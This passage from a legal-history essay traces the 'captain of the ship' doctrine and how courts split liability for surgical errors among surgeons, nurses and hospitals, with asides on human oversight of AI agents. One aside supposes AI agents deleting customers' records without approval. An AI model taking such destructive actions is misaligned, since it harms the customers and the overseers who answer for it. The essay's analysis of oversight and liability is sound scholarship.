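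Bok relied heavily on Kaplan's testimony for the second ground, much as the court had relied on Williams's in *McConnell*. Kaplan said that if he felt strongly that the anaesthesia should stop, he would tell the anaesthetist to stop, and "I think he would have to." Bok took this as proof that Kaplan had a right of control, which counts even if it is never used.

The power to stop someone's work is much weaker than the power to direct how he does it. In *Rockwell v. Kaplan*, Kaplan could have called off the operation, but he was in no position to tell a specialist's assistant where to put a needle, and he could not stop what he did not know about. Jones dissented again, pointing out that Kaplan had not chosen who would give the anaesthetic, was not in the room and had no authority there. The hospital would also bill Rockwell directly for the anaesthesia.

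### Two patients named Israel Abrams

In December 1957 Israel Abrams, an assistant professor of mathematics, entered the Albert Einstein Medical Center in Philadelphia to have his gall bladder removed. The hospital put him in Room 807. On the same day it admitted another Israel Abrams and put him in Room 342.

During the operation the professor went into shock and urgently needed blood. Peter Chodoff, the anaesthesiologist, saw that the bottle in the operating room was marked with the other room's number. He sent for Albert Kohn, the head technician of the blood bank. Kohn told him that the room number was a clerical error and that the blood was the right type, but it was type A and the professor's was type O. His kidneys failed and he died in January. The surgeon, Benjamin Lipschutz, had also left a sponge in the professor's abdomen.

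The jury found that neither doctor had been negligent but that another hospital employee had been. The professor's estate could not recover damages from the hospital because it had already released the hospital from any claim. The estate appealed, arguing that Lipschutz, as captain of the ship, was liable for the hospital's employees.

Biggs (1963) largely agreed in *Mazer v. Lipschutz*, a decision of the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. He ordered a new trial on whether Lipschutz, the surgeon, was liable for what Kohn, a blood bank technician, said. Witnesses disagreed about whether Kohn had put his head into the operating room or spoken from the scrub room next door, but Biggs thought it made no difference because Kohn was only about five feet away in either case. A technician could therefore become the surgeon's servant by coming to the door to answer someone else's question.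 Biggs admitted that Kaplan had no "realistic measure of control" over Stone in *Rockwell*, but he followed that decision anyway.

He refused to let a jury consider whether Chodoff was also liable for Kohn. He wrote that the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had never held "that there can be two captains of the ship simultaneously". Judge McLaughlin dissented on this point. He argued that Chodoff had more control over Kohn than Lipschutz did, because Chodoff had ordered the blood and called Kohn to account. McLaughlin called the captain doctrine a fiction and doubted that a surgeon would usually know enough about a specialist's procedure to control it effectively.

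When Biggs wrote about two captains, he was comparing two doctors. He considered the hospital elsewhere in the opinion, because the surgeon's estate argued that a patient who releases the hospital also releases the surgeon. He rejected that argument because the hospital and the surgeon were both vicariously liable. Nothing in his opinion, therefore, suggests that a surgeon's liability frees the hospital from its own, but lawyers for hospitals soon had a reason to read it that way.

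### Pennsylvania's hospitals lose their immunity

Mary Flagiello broke her ankle in a fall at the Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia and alleged that two employees had caused the fall. She was paying the hospital $24.50 a day and had to keep paying while it treated her ankle. The hospital replied that, as a charity, it could not be sued.

*Flagiello v. Pennsylvania Hospital* (Musmanno, 1965) ended the defence of charitable immunity in Pennsylvania. Musmanno found that the state's courts had adopted it in 1888 by following English rulings that English judges had already abandoned. Hospital finances had also changed. In 1963, patients' fees made up about 91% of the income of Pennsylvania's charitable hospitals. According to the Flagiellos, at least 96% of the hospitals that received state aid carried liability insurance. By Musmanno's count, at least 24 states had already abolished charitable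 immunity completely.

Musmanno also used the surgeons' cases against the hospital. In *McConnell*, *Yorston* and *Rockwell*, the court had said surgeons could be liable for the mistakes of people hospitals hired and paid. He asked what could excuse an intern's actual employer if a surgeon must pay for the intern's negligence under respondeat superior. He thought a hospital, which employs, supervises and pays its staff, was usually the "more logical entity" to pay for their negligence. Placing the cost on the doctor might also violate the principle that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

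After 1965, a patient in Pennsylvania could sue the hospital and could still sue the surgeon under the captain-of-the-ship cases, which remained good law. While hospitals were immune, they had no need of those cases. Now they could argue that the surgeon alone was liable for what happened in the operating room because the surgeon alone commanded it.

### A clamp in Pittsburgh

J. Huber Wagner, a surgeon Kathryn Tonsic had chosen, removed part of her colon at a Pittsburgh hospital. The hospital supplied two nurses, an intern and the instruments. Nobody counted the instruments, and Wagner closed the incision with a clamp still inside her. Tonsic and her husband sued him and the hospital.

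According to the dissent in the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Tonsic v. Wagner* (1972), the trial judge applied the captain doctrine by telling jurors that the nurses and the intern, who were hospital employees, had become the servants of Wagner, the surgeon, for the length of the operation, and that he was liable for them "to the exclusion of the hospital". The jury could only consider whether the hospital itself had been negligent in not having a rule that staff count the instruments. It found that the hospital had not been negligent and awarded the Tonsics $37,000 against Wagner alone.

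The judge defended his ruling by quoting Biggs's sentence about two captains. He also argued that leaving a clamp behind was a medical act that only a surgeon could perform, and that it would be "ludicrous" to blame anyone else. This is a reasonable argument about Wagner's own negligence, but it does not explain why a nurse who handed over the clamps and took them back could not also have been negligent, or why her employer should not pay if she was.

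The Tonsics asked for a new trial against the hospital. The Superior Court refused in an opinion that read only "Order affirmed", although the state's highest court had by then begun to retreat from the captain-of-the-ship rule. In *Thomas v. Hutchinson*, a surgeon had left the operating room while an intern and a resident closed the incision, and they left a sponge inside the patient. The trial judge ruled that the surgeon was liable for them as a matter of law. Jones (1971), who had dissented in *Yorston* and *Rockwell v. Kaplan*, wrote for the state's highest court that the ship comparison illustrated the ordinary borrowed-servant rule, so a jury had to decide who controlled the two assistants.

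Judge Hoffman, dissenting in the Superior Court, went further. He wrote that courts had created the captain doctrine so that patients hurt by negligence would have somebody solvent to sue, and that the trial judge had used it to take a defendant away from them. The only reason the question had not come up before 1965 was that nobody could sue the hospital. He pointed to the rule, quoted in *McConnell* itself, that one person can serve two masters in a single act. One master nearly always has more authority, so a rule that excused the other would excuse nearly every second employer.

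Hoffman would also have held the hospital liable for having no rule about counting instruments. The trial judge had told the jury that the surgeon would have to take part in the count while the patient lay open. Hoffman replied that a nurse could do it while the incision was being closed, by putting each instrument back in its place on the tray. He compared the hospital to the owners of tugboats that lost barges in a storm because the tugs had no radios for weather reports. A court had held those owners negligent in 1932, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

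The Tonsics won in December 1974. Manderino (1974), in *Tonsic Et Vir. v. Wagner*, held that a careless assistant may be serving the surgeon and the hospital at once, and that both may then be liable. *McConnell* had never held that only the surgeon could be liable. Pomeroy, in the same case, dissented from the order for a new trial against the hospital but broadly accepted the legal principles.

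Another trial judge protected a hospital in the same way, in a surgical clamp case that the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1975) called almost identical to the Pittsburgh one. The judge told the jury that it could find the hospital negligent only if the hospital knew or should have known that the clamp itself was dangerous. The Superior Court reversed that ruling because of *Tonsic*.

### The sponge count at Worley Hospital

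In Texas, Worley Hospital argued before the state's highest court for holding a single captain responsible. A surgeon named Sparger had operated on Sylvia Caldwell there and left a sponge about sixteen inches square in her abdomen.

In *Sparger v. Worley Hospital, Inc* (Pope, 1977), the hospital hired the nurses and assigned them to the operation, and Sparger, the surgeon, had no part in choosing them. The hospital's manual made the nurses responsible for all surgical counts, whoever was operating, and added in capitals that no other need was more important. If the numbers did not match, the nurses had to tell the surgeon at once and search. If the search failed, the patient had to have an X-ray at the hospital's expense, and the surgeon could not refuse.

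Before the operation, the scrub nurse, who hands the surgeon his instruments, counted the sponges while the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, watched and wrote down the number. Just before Sparger began to sew up the patient, the scrub nurse counted the clean sponges and the circulating nurse counted the used ones, and they reported that the total matched. They knew the procedure from the manual and followed it without anyone telling them to.

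The jury refused to find that Sparger had been negligent when he looked for sponges before closing. It found that the nurses had counted the sponges negligently and that they were not Sparger's borrowed employees while counting. The trial judge therefore gave judgment against the hospital alone.

An appeal court then held both Sparger and the hospital liable. Robinson (1975), in *Worley Hospital, Inc. v. Caldwell*, accepted that Sparger had been careful. But Sparger had testified that he was in charge of the nurses, "medically speaking", and she thought this made him liable for their mistake as a matter of law. She followed *Tonsic* in holding the hospital liable too, and ordered Sparger and the hospital to pay Caldwell a total of $21,644.90.

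Both defendants went to the Supreme Court of Texas. Sparger argued that he should not pay for other people's negligence. The hospital's main defence was the captain doctrine, which courts had adopted to help patients. The hospital argued that the doctrine had made the nurses Sparger's employees alone, so he should pay everything.

Pope rejected the captain-of-the-ship rule. He wrote that the jury's finding about the nurses would have settled any other kind of case, and he saw no reason to give surgeons a heavier liability than everyone else. He quoted Justice Felix Frankfurter's complaint that an apt phrase leads to "lazy repetition" until judges treat it as a legal formula. The *McConnell* court had compared the surgeon to a ship's captain and then sent the case to a jury, but later courts turned the comparison into what Pope called "a false special rule of agency".

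Pope also challenged the comparison itself, writing that a real captain has supreme authority over his crew but does not take personal responsibility for their misconduct or crimes. *McConnell* had cited cases for the rule that captains are personally liable for their crews' negligence, and Blumenreich likewise describes maritime law as making the captain liable for negligence by any member of the crew. The two accounts may not contradict each other directly, since misconduct and crime are different from carelessness, but Pope cited no authority for his. Whether he was right about captains hardly matters to his conclusion, because even if they are liable for their crews' negligence, that would not show that surgeons should be liable for nurses' negligence.

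Justice Sam Johnson dissented. He wrote that a patient chooses a particular surgeon, relies on that surgeon's judgement, and expects to be protected from everyone else's carelessness while unconscious. He also thought that surgeons would take every possible precaution if they knew they would be liable for any negligence in the room. He argued that a surgeon with no right to control the staff should still be liable, for failing to insist on having that right.

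Patients' reliance on surgeons is a good reason for surgeons to owe them more than a bystander would. It is a weaker reason to make surgeons pay when they have done everything a careful surgeon would do, and patients rely on the hospital as well. The evidence in the case was mixed on prevention. Sparger had asked for a further count before he closed the skin, which the scrub nurse said the hospital's rules did not require, so a surgeon could add precautions. But the nurses still missed the sponge, and only the hospital could retrain them or rewrite the manual. Johnson's last argument is fair to an independent surgeon who can take his patients elsewhere, but it would be hard on an employee, who may have to choose between supervising without enough control and losing her job.

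Johnson also thought that Sparger had a right of control even by the majority's own test. The nurses had testified that they followed a surgeon's orders, and one said they did so without question. Pope thought reasonable people could disagree about what this proved. On a motion for rehearing in March 1977, his court sent the case back to the appeal court to decide whether the jury's finding went too heavily against the evidence. Robinson (1977), in *Worley Hospital, Inc. v. Caldwell*, concluded that it did not, so the hospital alone had to pay.

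The witnesses hardly disagreed about the facts, yet the jury found that Sparger had not borrowed the nurses, while Robinson in 1975 and Johnson in 1977 thought it obvious that he controlled them. This unpredictability is a real drawback of the ordinary rule. Blumenreich thinks courts liked the captain doctrine partly because it let them decide cases without looking at the facts. That made the outcomes predictable, but it sometimes made surgeons liable for people they did not control.

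### A blameless surgeon and a hospital that could not pay in full

In November 1993 Jay Seldera removed Norvin Lewis's gall bladder at Lakeland Medical Center in Elkhorn, Wisconsin. Two nurses counted the sponges four times and thought they had them all. Seldera had to operate again in January to take out the one they had missed.

The hospital accepted that it was liable for its nurses. But the county owned it, and state law limited a public hospital's liability to $50,000. Lewis's damages were $150,000, so he settled with the hospital for the maximum and sought the rest from Seldera. Lewis conceded that Seldera had not been negligent and dropped every claim except vicarious liability so that the court could decide the case on agreed facts. He also did not argue that the nurses were Seldera's borrowed servants. The trial judge still ruled for Lewis, saying that the doctor is the captain of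 the ship and "responsible for everything". The state's court of appeals reversed the ruling.

Wilcox (2001), in *Norvin Lewis v. Physicians Insurance Company of Wisconsin*, sided with the court of appeals. He reasoned that people are normally liable only for their own wrongs, and called vicarious liability a severe exception. No appellate court in Wisconsin had used the captain doctrine to hold a doctor liable. Wilcox considered the doctrine an outdated product of charitable immunity, because patients could now sue hospitals that were richer, insured and better able to prevent negligence by their staff. He added in a footnote that specialisation had reduced the surgeon's control of the operating room.

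Lewis could object that his hospital was still partly immune. The cap left him $100,000 short, and courts had once used the doctrine to fill such gaps. Wilcox admitted that the result was harsh, but thought the legislature had chosen the cap and should be the one to change it. He also argued that if surgeons had to pay the difference at public hospitals, they would prefer to work at private ones, and patients who depended on public hospitals would suffer. This is less worrying than it sounds, because according to his own figures, Wisconsin had only three government-owned hospitals by 2001, apart from psychiatric ones, and Lakeland was no longer one of them.

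Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson, joined by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, agreed with the result but wrote separately to keep later courts from reading the decision too broadly. She wanted judges to forget the "picturesque language" about ships and look at the facts of each case. She wrote that a surgeon could still be liable for nurses he controlled, and that the agreed facts did not show whether Seldera had controlled these two. A surgeon could also be negligent himself for failing to supervise, regardless of the hospital's procedures, because customary practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. She added that nobody had properly argued whether a surgeon has a non-delegable duty to remove sponges, which would make him liable even if he had taken all reasonable care.

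Her warning matters because the majority gave some weight to the hospital's written procedures, which assigned the counting to the nurses. If courts decided liability by such documents, an organisation could move responsibility from one person to another by rewriting its manual. A company could likewise make an overseer answer for everything her AI agents do by writing that into her job description.

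### Why courts gave up the rule

Judges and commentators have offered three explanations for the rule's decline: hospitals became solvent and open to lawsuits, surgeons lost control of increasingly specialised teams, and the rule was inconsistent with the rest of the law. All three are partly true, but the order of events most strongly supports the change in hospitals' liability, at least in Pennsylvania.

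Specialisation came too early to explain much of the rule's decline by itself. Time magazine reported that Frank Lahey, a leading Boston surgeon who died in 1953, thought anaesthesia had perhaps advanced more than surgery in recent years. According to the article, the surgeon still had "complete responsibility" for whatever happened to a patient on the table. Blumenreich doubts that surgeons commanded the whole operating room even in 1949. In *Rockwell*, the court held Kaplan liable for the anaesthesia in 1961, although he plainly did not control it. Ten years later, when hospitals could be sued, the same court would not assume that a surgeon controlled even his own assistants.

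This explanation also fits the missed sponges poorly, since counting does not require a specialist. Instead, hospitals had taken over organising the work. In 1936, a California court told a surgeon that he should have made sure a nurse was counting. By the time of *Sparger*, the hospital's manual required a count at every operation. LSU Law lists the sponge count among the tasks that hospitals control, even inside the operating room.

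The doctrinal inconsistency is as old as the rule. Jones explained it clearly in 1959 and 1961, and lost both times. His view prevailed in 1971, after *Flagiello*, which suggests that the court found his arguments easier to accept once a ruling for the surgeon no longer left the patient with nobody to sue. But the arguments also had force of their own, since Pope's opinion in *Sparger* never mentions charitable immunity and relies entirely on the unfairness of a special rule for surgeons.

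Two deaths from the wrong blood also fit the view that the surgeon was mainly a substitute defendant for a hospital with charitable immunity. In Washington, D.C., a federal appeals court had rejected that immunity in 1942. *National Homeopathic Hospital v. Phillips* (Proctor, 1950) describes a judgment there against the hospital itself, after a technician wrongly reported that a patient's blood was compatible. In Philadelphia, where hospitals were still immune, Professor Abrams's estate sued his doctors over much the same mistake. Two cases prove little, however, and the estate had released the hospital from liability, which could also explain why it sued the doctors.

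In other states, it is harder to tell why courts moved away from the doctrine, because hospitals lost their immunity and surgery became more specialised over roughly the same decades. Wilcox lists nine states whose courts had rejected, abandoned or limited it, citing decisions that all date from 1971 or later. Some of those courts gave more than one reason. Oregon's court said in 1972 that surgeons could no longer directly supervise everyone in the room and that charitable immunity had ended.

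The end of immunity explains *Lewis* less well than it explains the other cases. In both *Lewis* and the 1959 Pennsylvania case, the law protected the hospital and the patient was badly hurt, so a court concerned only with compensation would have had almost as much reason to hold Seldera liable as the Pennsylvania judges had to hold Pennell liable. But the Wisconsin court left Lewis with a third of his damages rather than take the rest from a surgeon who everyone agreed had done nothing wrong.

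## What replaced the surgeon's liability, and where it survives

Where courts dropped the captain-of-the-ship rule, they applied ordinary negligence law instead. Surgeons and nurses are each liable for their own carelessness, and the hospital is liable for that of its employees. This works well when a hospital nurse makes an identifiable mistake, but less well when the careless doctor is not an employee or when the harm comes from poor organisation rather than from any one person. Courts filled much of that gap by giving hospitals duties of their own.

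### The hospital's own duties

Linda Thompson arrived at Nason Hospital in Pennsylvania on 16 March 1978 with head and leg injuries from a road accident. Her husband told the emergency staff that she took Coumadin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. Edward Schultz, a general practitioner who had treated her before, was making his rounds and took charge of her care. He had no specific training in dosing such drugs, so he phoned her cardiologist's office for advice.

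The next morning she could not move her left foot. The day after that, doctors noted more bleeding, and one of them approved stopping Coumadin while continuing heparin, another drug that prevents clotting. By 19 March her whole left side was paralysed. Schultz sent her to a medical centre in Hershey, where tests showed a large pool of blood in her brain.

The Thompsons sued the hospital as well as Schultz. The hospital argued that it had no duty to observe, supervise or control her treatment, and the trial judge dismissed it from the case. Writing for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, Zappala (1991) disagreed and held that a hospital must take reasonable care to keep its buildings and equipment safe, choose and retain only competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care. A hospital that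 fails in these duties commits corporate negligence. It owes the duties directly to the patient and cannot delegate them, so the patient does not have to prove that any particular doctor or nurse was negligent.

The patient does have to show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the defect or procedure that caused the harm. This requirement could have shielded hospitals whose managers stay away from the wards. But Zappala also held that staff must report abnormalities in a patient's treatment or condition, first to the doctor in charge and then, if the doctor does nothing, to the hospital authorities. If they fail to report a change, or to question an order that departs from standard practice, the hospital is liable for the resulting injury.

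An association of Pennsylvania hospitals objected that no hospital could review every doctor's judgement every day. That is a fair point, but the Thompsons were complaining about failures that were easier to fix. They said that the hospital had ignored its own rules on consulting other doctors, and that its staff had watched Mrs Thompson deteriorate for days without acting. The court thought there was enough evidence for a trial.

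Pennsylvania judges still disagree about how much oversight the duty requires. In a case against Wilkes-Barre General Hospital, Kunselman (2023) argued in dissent that a jury should have heard the patient's claim of corporate negligence. Olson (2023) agreed with the majority that the claim had failed but admitted that earlier decisions had created some confusion.

If a company's AI agents deleted customers' records, the customers could similarly blame the company for having no rule requiring approval for mass deletions, without first proving that the overseer was careless. If a court also required proof that the company knew of the problem, an overseer's earlier warning that she could not keep up would be valuable evidence.

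### What surgeons still have to do themselves

Surgeons kept some responsibility for the people around them. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 510. Derivative Liability of Surgeon* (2023) quotes a passage in its notes for judges saying that a doctor can be liable for a hospital nurse's mistake if he could have discovered it by taking ordinary care, was careless in letting that nurse treat the patient, or could have prevented the harm and did not. In each case the doctor is himself at fault. A surgeon who goes home before an inexperienced trainee has closed the incision may be liable on this basis, and so may one who carries on operating while the patient is visibly in distress.

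Physician's Weekly calls the classic captain doctrine "largely a zombie" and says many courts now let juries consider whether the surgeon could have stepped in to correct a colleague. This seems a better test than asking who had authority to give orders in the room. It would have helped the obstetrician in *McConnell*, who was too busy to watch the intern.

A surgeon must also check his own work, even when someone else is checking it. AORN's *Both Surgeon and Hospital at Fault for Lost Sponge, Court Rules* describes a Louisiana case in which a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, Brenna Davis, during weight-loss surgery. He argued that the hospital was more to blame because its staff had the job of counting the sponges. The court found the surgeon and the hospital equally at fault, because a surgeon should feel around the wound for sponges no matter how elaborate the count is.

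Even when a court divides fault among several people, one of them may have to pay all the damages. Capozzola and Terrence (2025), in *NJ Appeals Court Affirms Full Liability for Surgeon Despite Shared Fault*, report on a surgeon who was 60% at fault for a patient's death and had to pay the entire $1.6 million verdict. New Jersey law can require this of any defendant with at least 60% of the fault. The surgeon therefore paid for other people's mistakes, as surgeons did under the captain doctrine, but only because his own share of the fault was large enough.

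### When a surgeon may trust the count

Tacoma General Hospital, in Washington State, had a written procedure for counting sponges, much like the one in *Sparger*. It made counting a separate job and assigned two nurses to each count. The nurses recorded in their notes on the operation that the totals matched, or told the surgeon if they did not.

Near the end of a hernia operation there, the nurses told the surgeon, Anderson, that the counts matched, and they initialled the record. Later, while dictating his report, Anderson realised he could not remember taking out one of the sponges. He checked the record, which listed the counts as correct, then asked the nurses and learned that they had counted that sponge while it was still inside the patient. An X-ray confirmed that it was there. Anderson told the patient, Van Hook, who was still in the recovery room, and removed the sponge the same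 day.

The trial judge held Anderson liable, but Morgan (1992) reversed the decision in *Van Hook v. Anderson*. He accepted that a forgotten sponge normally allows a court to infer that the surgeon in charge was negligent, but here the other evidence removed that inference. Counting was the nurses' job, they had told Anderson that the totals matched, and he had no reason to doubt them. Van Hook's own expert agreed that a surgeon closing an incision may rely on the nurses' count.

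Anderson was not vicariously liable either. Washington courts still used the phrase "captain of the ship", but only for surgeons who directed or controlled the careless assistant. The hospital's policy fixed how the nurses counted, and Anderson had given no orders about the counting. Morgan allowed for a different result if evidence about the operation or the surgeon's other duties showed that a reasonable surgeon would not have relied on the nurses. This fits *Ales* in 1936, where the surgeon should have noticed that nobody was counting.

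The record contained only the result of the count, so it did not protect Van Hook. Anderson discovered the mistake by asking how the nurses had reached that result.

Sponges can be hard to count. One surgeon told KUOW's *Sponges, Tools and More Left Inside Washington Hospital Patients* that they start out clean and white but end up crumpled, soaked in blood and hard to distinguish from the surrounding tissue. Some hospitals hang used sponges in racks so that the whole team can see them.

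Cima and colleagues (2008), in *Incidence and Characteristics of Potential and Actual Retained Foreign Object Events in Surgical Patients*, examined 191,168 operations at the Mayo Clinic. They found 34 in which surgeons had left an object inside the patient, about one in every 5,500. In 21 of the 34, staff had reported the count as correct. Counts in general are more reliable than that figure suggests, because the team usually finds a sponge when a count shows it is missing, so the sponges that stay in patients tend to be the ones the count missed. A surgeon who only asks whether the count was correct will therefore miss most of the remaining errors. To catch them, he needs a check that does not depend on the count, such as feeling inside the wound or taking an X-ray.

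### California keeps the captain

O'Greata Fields was 75 and had already lost her left leg when Frank Yusuf operated on the blocked arteries in her right leg in September 2002. The next day he operated again to remove a clot. The notes for the second operation showed only one sponge count, which the nurses reported as correct. In October Yusuf opened the infected wound and found a sponge deep behind her knee. Gangrene developed, and four days later he amputated the leg.

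The hospital settled. A jury found that Yusuf had not been negligent, but in *Baumgardner v. Yusuf* (also known as *Fields v. Yusuf*), Doi Todd (2006) overturned the verdict because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong instructions. She held that a surgeon's duty to remove sponges is non-delegable. Yusuf was not automatically liable, but he would have to show why missing the sponge was reasonable in this particular operation. Expert evidence that surgeons generally rely on nurses' counts would not be enough, although much the same evidence had been enough for Anderson in Washington.

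Doi Todd also kept the captain-of-the-ship doctrine. Yusuf, the surgeon, argued that the doctrine was no longer needed once charitable immunity had ended, but she thought it was also justified because a helpless patient trusts the surgeon to look after her. He also argued that the hospital's rules controlled how the nurses counted. She replied that his authority to decide when to close the wound and to order a count mattered more.

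Chavez dissented in *Baumgardner v. Yusuf*. The hospital had trained the nurses and told them when and how to count, and Yusuf had searched the wound and called for the count before closing. "He could have done no more", Chavez wrote. But Yusuf could have asked for a second count. His own expert testified that operations on an arm or leg usually need two, and that a surgeon who does not get a final count should ask for one. That testimony is a good reason to let another jury decide whether Yusuf was careless, but not to make him pay for the nurses' carelessness if he wasn't.

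The state's highest court declined to review the case in February 2007, and that April the Judicial Council of California revised its standard jury instruction. The old version made a surgeon responsible for assistants only if he had "direct control over how they perform their duties". Under the 2023 edition, he is responsible for the negligence of medical staff who are under his "supervision and control" and actively taking part in the operation. According to its notes, California courts disagree about whether the doctrine is still good law, and in 1982 an appeal court described it as unrealistic in modern hospitals. Surgeons are generally not liable for anaesthesiologists who work independently.

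A supplier also could not use the captain-of-the-ship doctrine to reduce its own liability. In *Thomas v. Intermedics Orthopedics, Inc* (Johnson, 1996), a jury put half the liability on the surgeon and half on the company that supplied an artificial joint or similar implant. The company objected that the trial judge had withdrawn a captain-of-the-ship instruction, but it lost.

### Colorado keeps it inside the operating room

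Colorado's version is stricter. In *Krane v. Saint Anthony Hospital Systems* (1987), the state's appeal court held that once a surgeon takes control of the operating room, he is liable for the negligence of everyone working under his supervision. Eldad Vered delivered Gloria Ochoa's baby by caesarean. His nurses told him that they had counted all the sponges, but one was still inside her. According to Courthouse News, she won $1 million and the jury found Vered 90% liable. The hospital's protocol made the nurses responsible for counting. In *Ochoa v. Vered* (2008), the appeal court held that this did not overcome the presumption that a surgeon can order them to count again.

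This presumption is harsh on a surgeon who has no reason to want another count. Vered could have ordered one, but a surgeon can always order one more check. If that power is enough to make him liable, the care he took makes little difference.

The Colorado court found a limit in 2013. William Settle had broken ribs and a collapsed lung after his all-terrain vehicle landed on him. Janet Basinger, the emergency doctor, decided to send him to Denver, and an independent air ambulance service sent nurses to collect him. While Basinger was putting a tube into his chest, the nurses tried twice to put another down his throat and failed, as did a second doctor. Surgeons in Denver later had to repair tears in his windpipe and esophagus.

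In *Settle v. Basinger*, Carparelli (2013) refused to apply the captain doctrine to Basinger, although she was in charge of the emergency room and close by, and the nurses admitted that the doctor present was in charge of the patient. She had not chosen the nurses, who followed their employer's protocols and worked under the licence of one of that employer's doctors. Settle also could not claim that she had supervised them negligently, because he gave no reason why she should have expected these nurses to be dangerous.

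Carparelli's reasons are convincing, but they also count against the rule inside the operating room, where surgeons rarely choose the nurses and the nurses follow the hospital's protocols. He noted that a growing majority of state courts had rejected the doctrine as outdated.

### A medical student in Georgia

The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2024), which the American Law Institute's members approved in May 2024, has fifteen sections on medical malpractice. They focus on what is specific to medicine and leave general tort topics to other volumes. The Supreme Court of Georgia also relied on general principles in May 2025, when it considered whether two doctors could be liable for a student.

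Jacqueline Statham had a hysterectomy in August 2019. A medical student helped by holding a sponge on a stick inside her vagina and moving it as the doctors directed, so that they could see where to cut. The doctors checked its position at the start, but at some point the student took it out and put it in the rectum, and the doctors cut the rectal wall.

The student's college paid the doctors' practice $4,000 for each completed placement. Their contract stated that students were not employees or agents of the practice "for any purpose". The lead opinion in the lower appeal court treated this as decisive, but Colvin (2025), in *Statham v. Quang*, disagreed. She explained that someone who actually takes control of another person's work can legally become that person's master, even without a right to control it. A jury could find that the doctors had taken control, despite the contract, because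 they told the student where to put the stick and how to move it.

Georgia law protected the student, but not her supervisors, from being sued for ordinary negligence. Under Colvin, the borrowed-servant rule in Georgia is only a defence for the regular employer. To use it, a hospital must show that it gave up control of the employee, that the surgeon was supervising directly, and that the task required professional judgement rather than clerical work.

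Under this approach, organisations cannot easily shift liability by rewriting their documents. An overseer who in fact directed every step of an AI agent's work also could not rely much on a contract saying she was not responsible.

### One anaesthesiologist, four patients

None of these rules limits how many people one surgeon may supervise. American anaesthesia does have a limit, but it comes from payment rules. An anaesthesiologist often directs several nurse anaesthetists or trainees in different operating rooms. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays for this as "medical direction" only if the anaesthesiologist directs no more than four cases at once.

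Medicare's regulations also describe what directing means. For each patient, the anaesthesiologist must:

- examine the patient beforehand and prescribe the anaesthetic plan;
- take part personally in the most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking the patient up where these apply;
- make sure that a qualified person does anything the anaesthesiologist does not do;
- check on the patient at frequent intervals and remain physically available for emergencies;
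- provide whatever care the patient needs afterwards.

The anaesthesiologist generally cannot do other work in the meantime, except for a few short tasks such as handling a brief emergency nearby. A fifth case is legal, but Medicare pays much less for it. Staying within the limit does not prove that the anaesthesiologist was careful.

The list of tasks may matter more than the number of patients. One person can manage four patients who need attention at different times, but may not be able to manage two who wake up at the same moment. Engineers study a similar limit called fan-out, which is the number of machines one person can supervise before some have to wait.

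In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) tested whether the number of operations an anaesthesiologist covers at once affects patients' outcomes. They used the records of 578,815 adults who had major surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. For each patient, they calculated the average number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering during that patient's operation. They then matched patients who were similar in other ways and counted those who died within 30 days or had a major complication.

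| Average number of operations covered | Patients who died or had a major complication, after adjustment |
|---|---|
| More than one, up to two | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% |

The relative increase from the first group to the last is about 14%, or seven more patients in every thousand. The added risk is small for each patient but would affect many people across a country, and it occurs within Medicare's limit of four. However, hospitals did not assign anaesthesiologists at random. On days when one had to cover four rooms, the hospital may also have been short of nurses or beds, and matching cannot remove differences missing from the records. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect, but does not prove, that spreading supervision across more rooms harms patients.

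Surgeons at teaching hospitals sometimes run two operations that overlap, leaving trainees to open or close. Medicare requires the surgeon to be present for the critical parts of both, so those parts cannot happen at the same time. *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes* (Sun et al., 2019) studied 66,430 hip, knee, spine, brain and heart-bypass operations at eight medical centres, of which about 12% overlapped with another. After adjustment, 1.9% of patients in overlapping operations died in hospital, compared with 1.6% of the others, and 12.8% had complications, compared with 11.8%. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Overlapping operations took about half an hour longer.

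Among high-risk patients, though, 5.8% died after overlapping operations and 4.7% after non-overlapping ones. This study was not randomised either, and surgeons presumably avoid overlapping the operations that worry them most, which would make overlapping look safer than it is. The results suggest that dividing a supervisor's attention may do little harm in routine cases and more in difficult ones, so a single limit for all patients is probably too crude.

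### Did surgeons stop watching?

LSU Law accepts that abandoning the captain doctrine better reflects how operating rooms work, but argues that it reduces the surgeon's incentive to ensure that everyone on the team is competent. The guide gives no evidence for this, though it is plausible in theory for the reason the dissenting judge gave in *Sparger*. A surgeon liable only for their own negligence has less reason to order a third count or speak privately to a manager about a careless nurse.

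Probably little is lost when the surgeon is no longer liable for the hospital's nurses. He still has to search the wound, respond to warning signs and stop work that he can see is unsafe. He usually cannot choose or dismiss the nurses, so making him liable for them gives him an incentive he can do little to act on. His insurer would pay most of the damages anyway. In Tacoma, Anderson went looking for the missing sponge even though his nurses had reported in writing that the count was correct, and he told his patient at once.

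The hospital's incentives matter at least as much, because the hospital trains the nurses and decides how many to employ. The Pennsylvania trial judges who used the captain doctrine to excuse hospitals weakened those incentives. Holding both the surgeon and the hospital liable avoids that problem, but a careful surgeon still pays for someone else's mistake.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that greater liability was mostly not associated with better care. But those studies mainly compared stronger and weaker liability for doctors and hospitals in general, not rules about who pays for a nurse's mistake. A more direct test would compare how often surgeons leave sponges in patients in Colorado and in states that rejected the captain doctrine. Because this happens so rarely, the test would need a very large number of operations,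 and the hospitals would have to report their mistakes in the same way.

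## How many machines or agents one person can supervise

Liability may give an overseer a reason to watch her agents more carefully, but it cannot increase her capacity for attention. In the 1940s, psychologists began measuring how long people can keep watch effectively, and engineers later studied how many robots or drones one operator could run. Their work gives a rough way to judge whether one person can really supervise ten AI agents.

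### Watching for something that rarely happens

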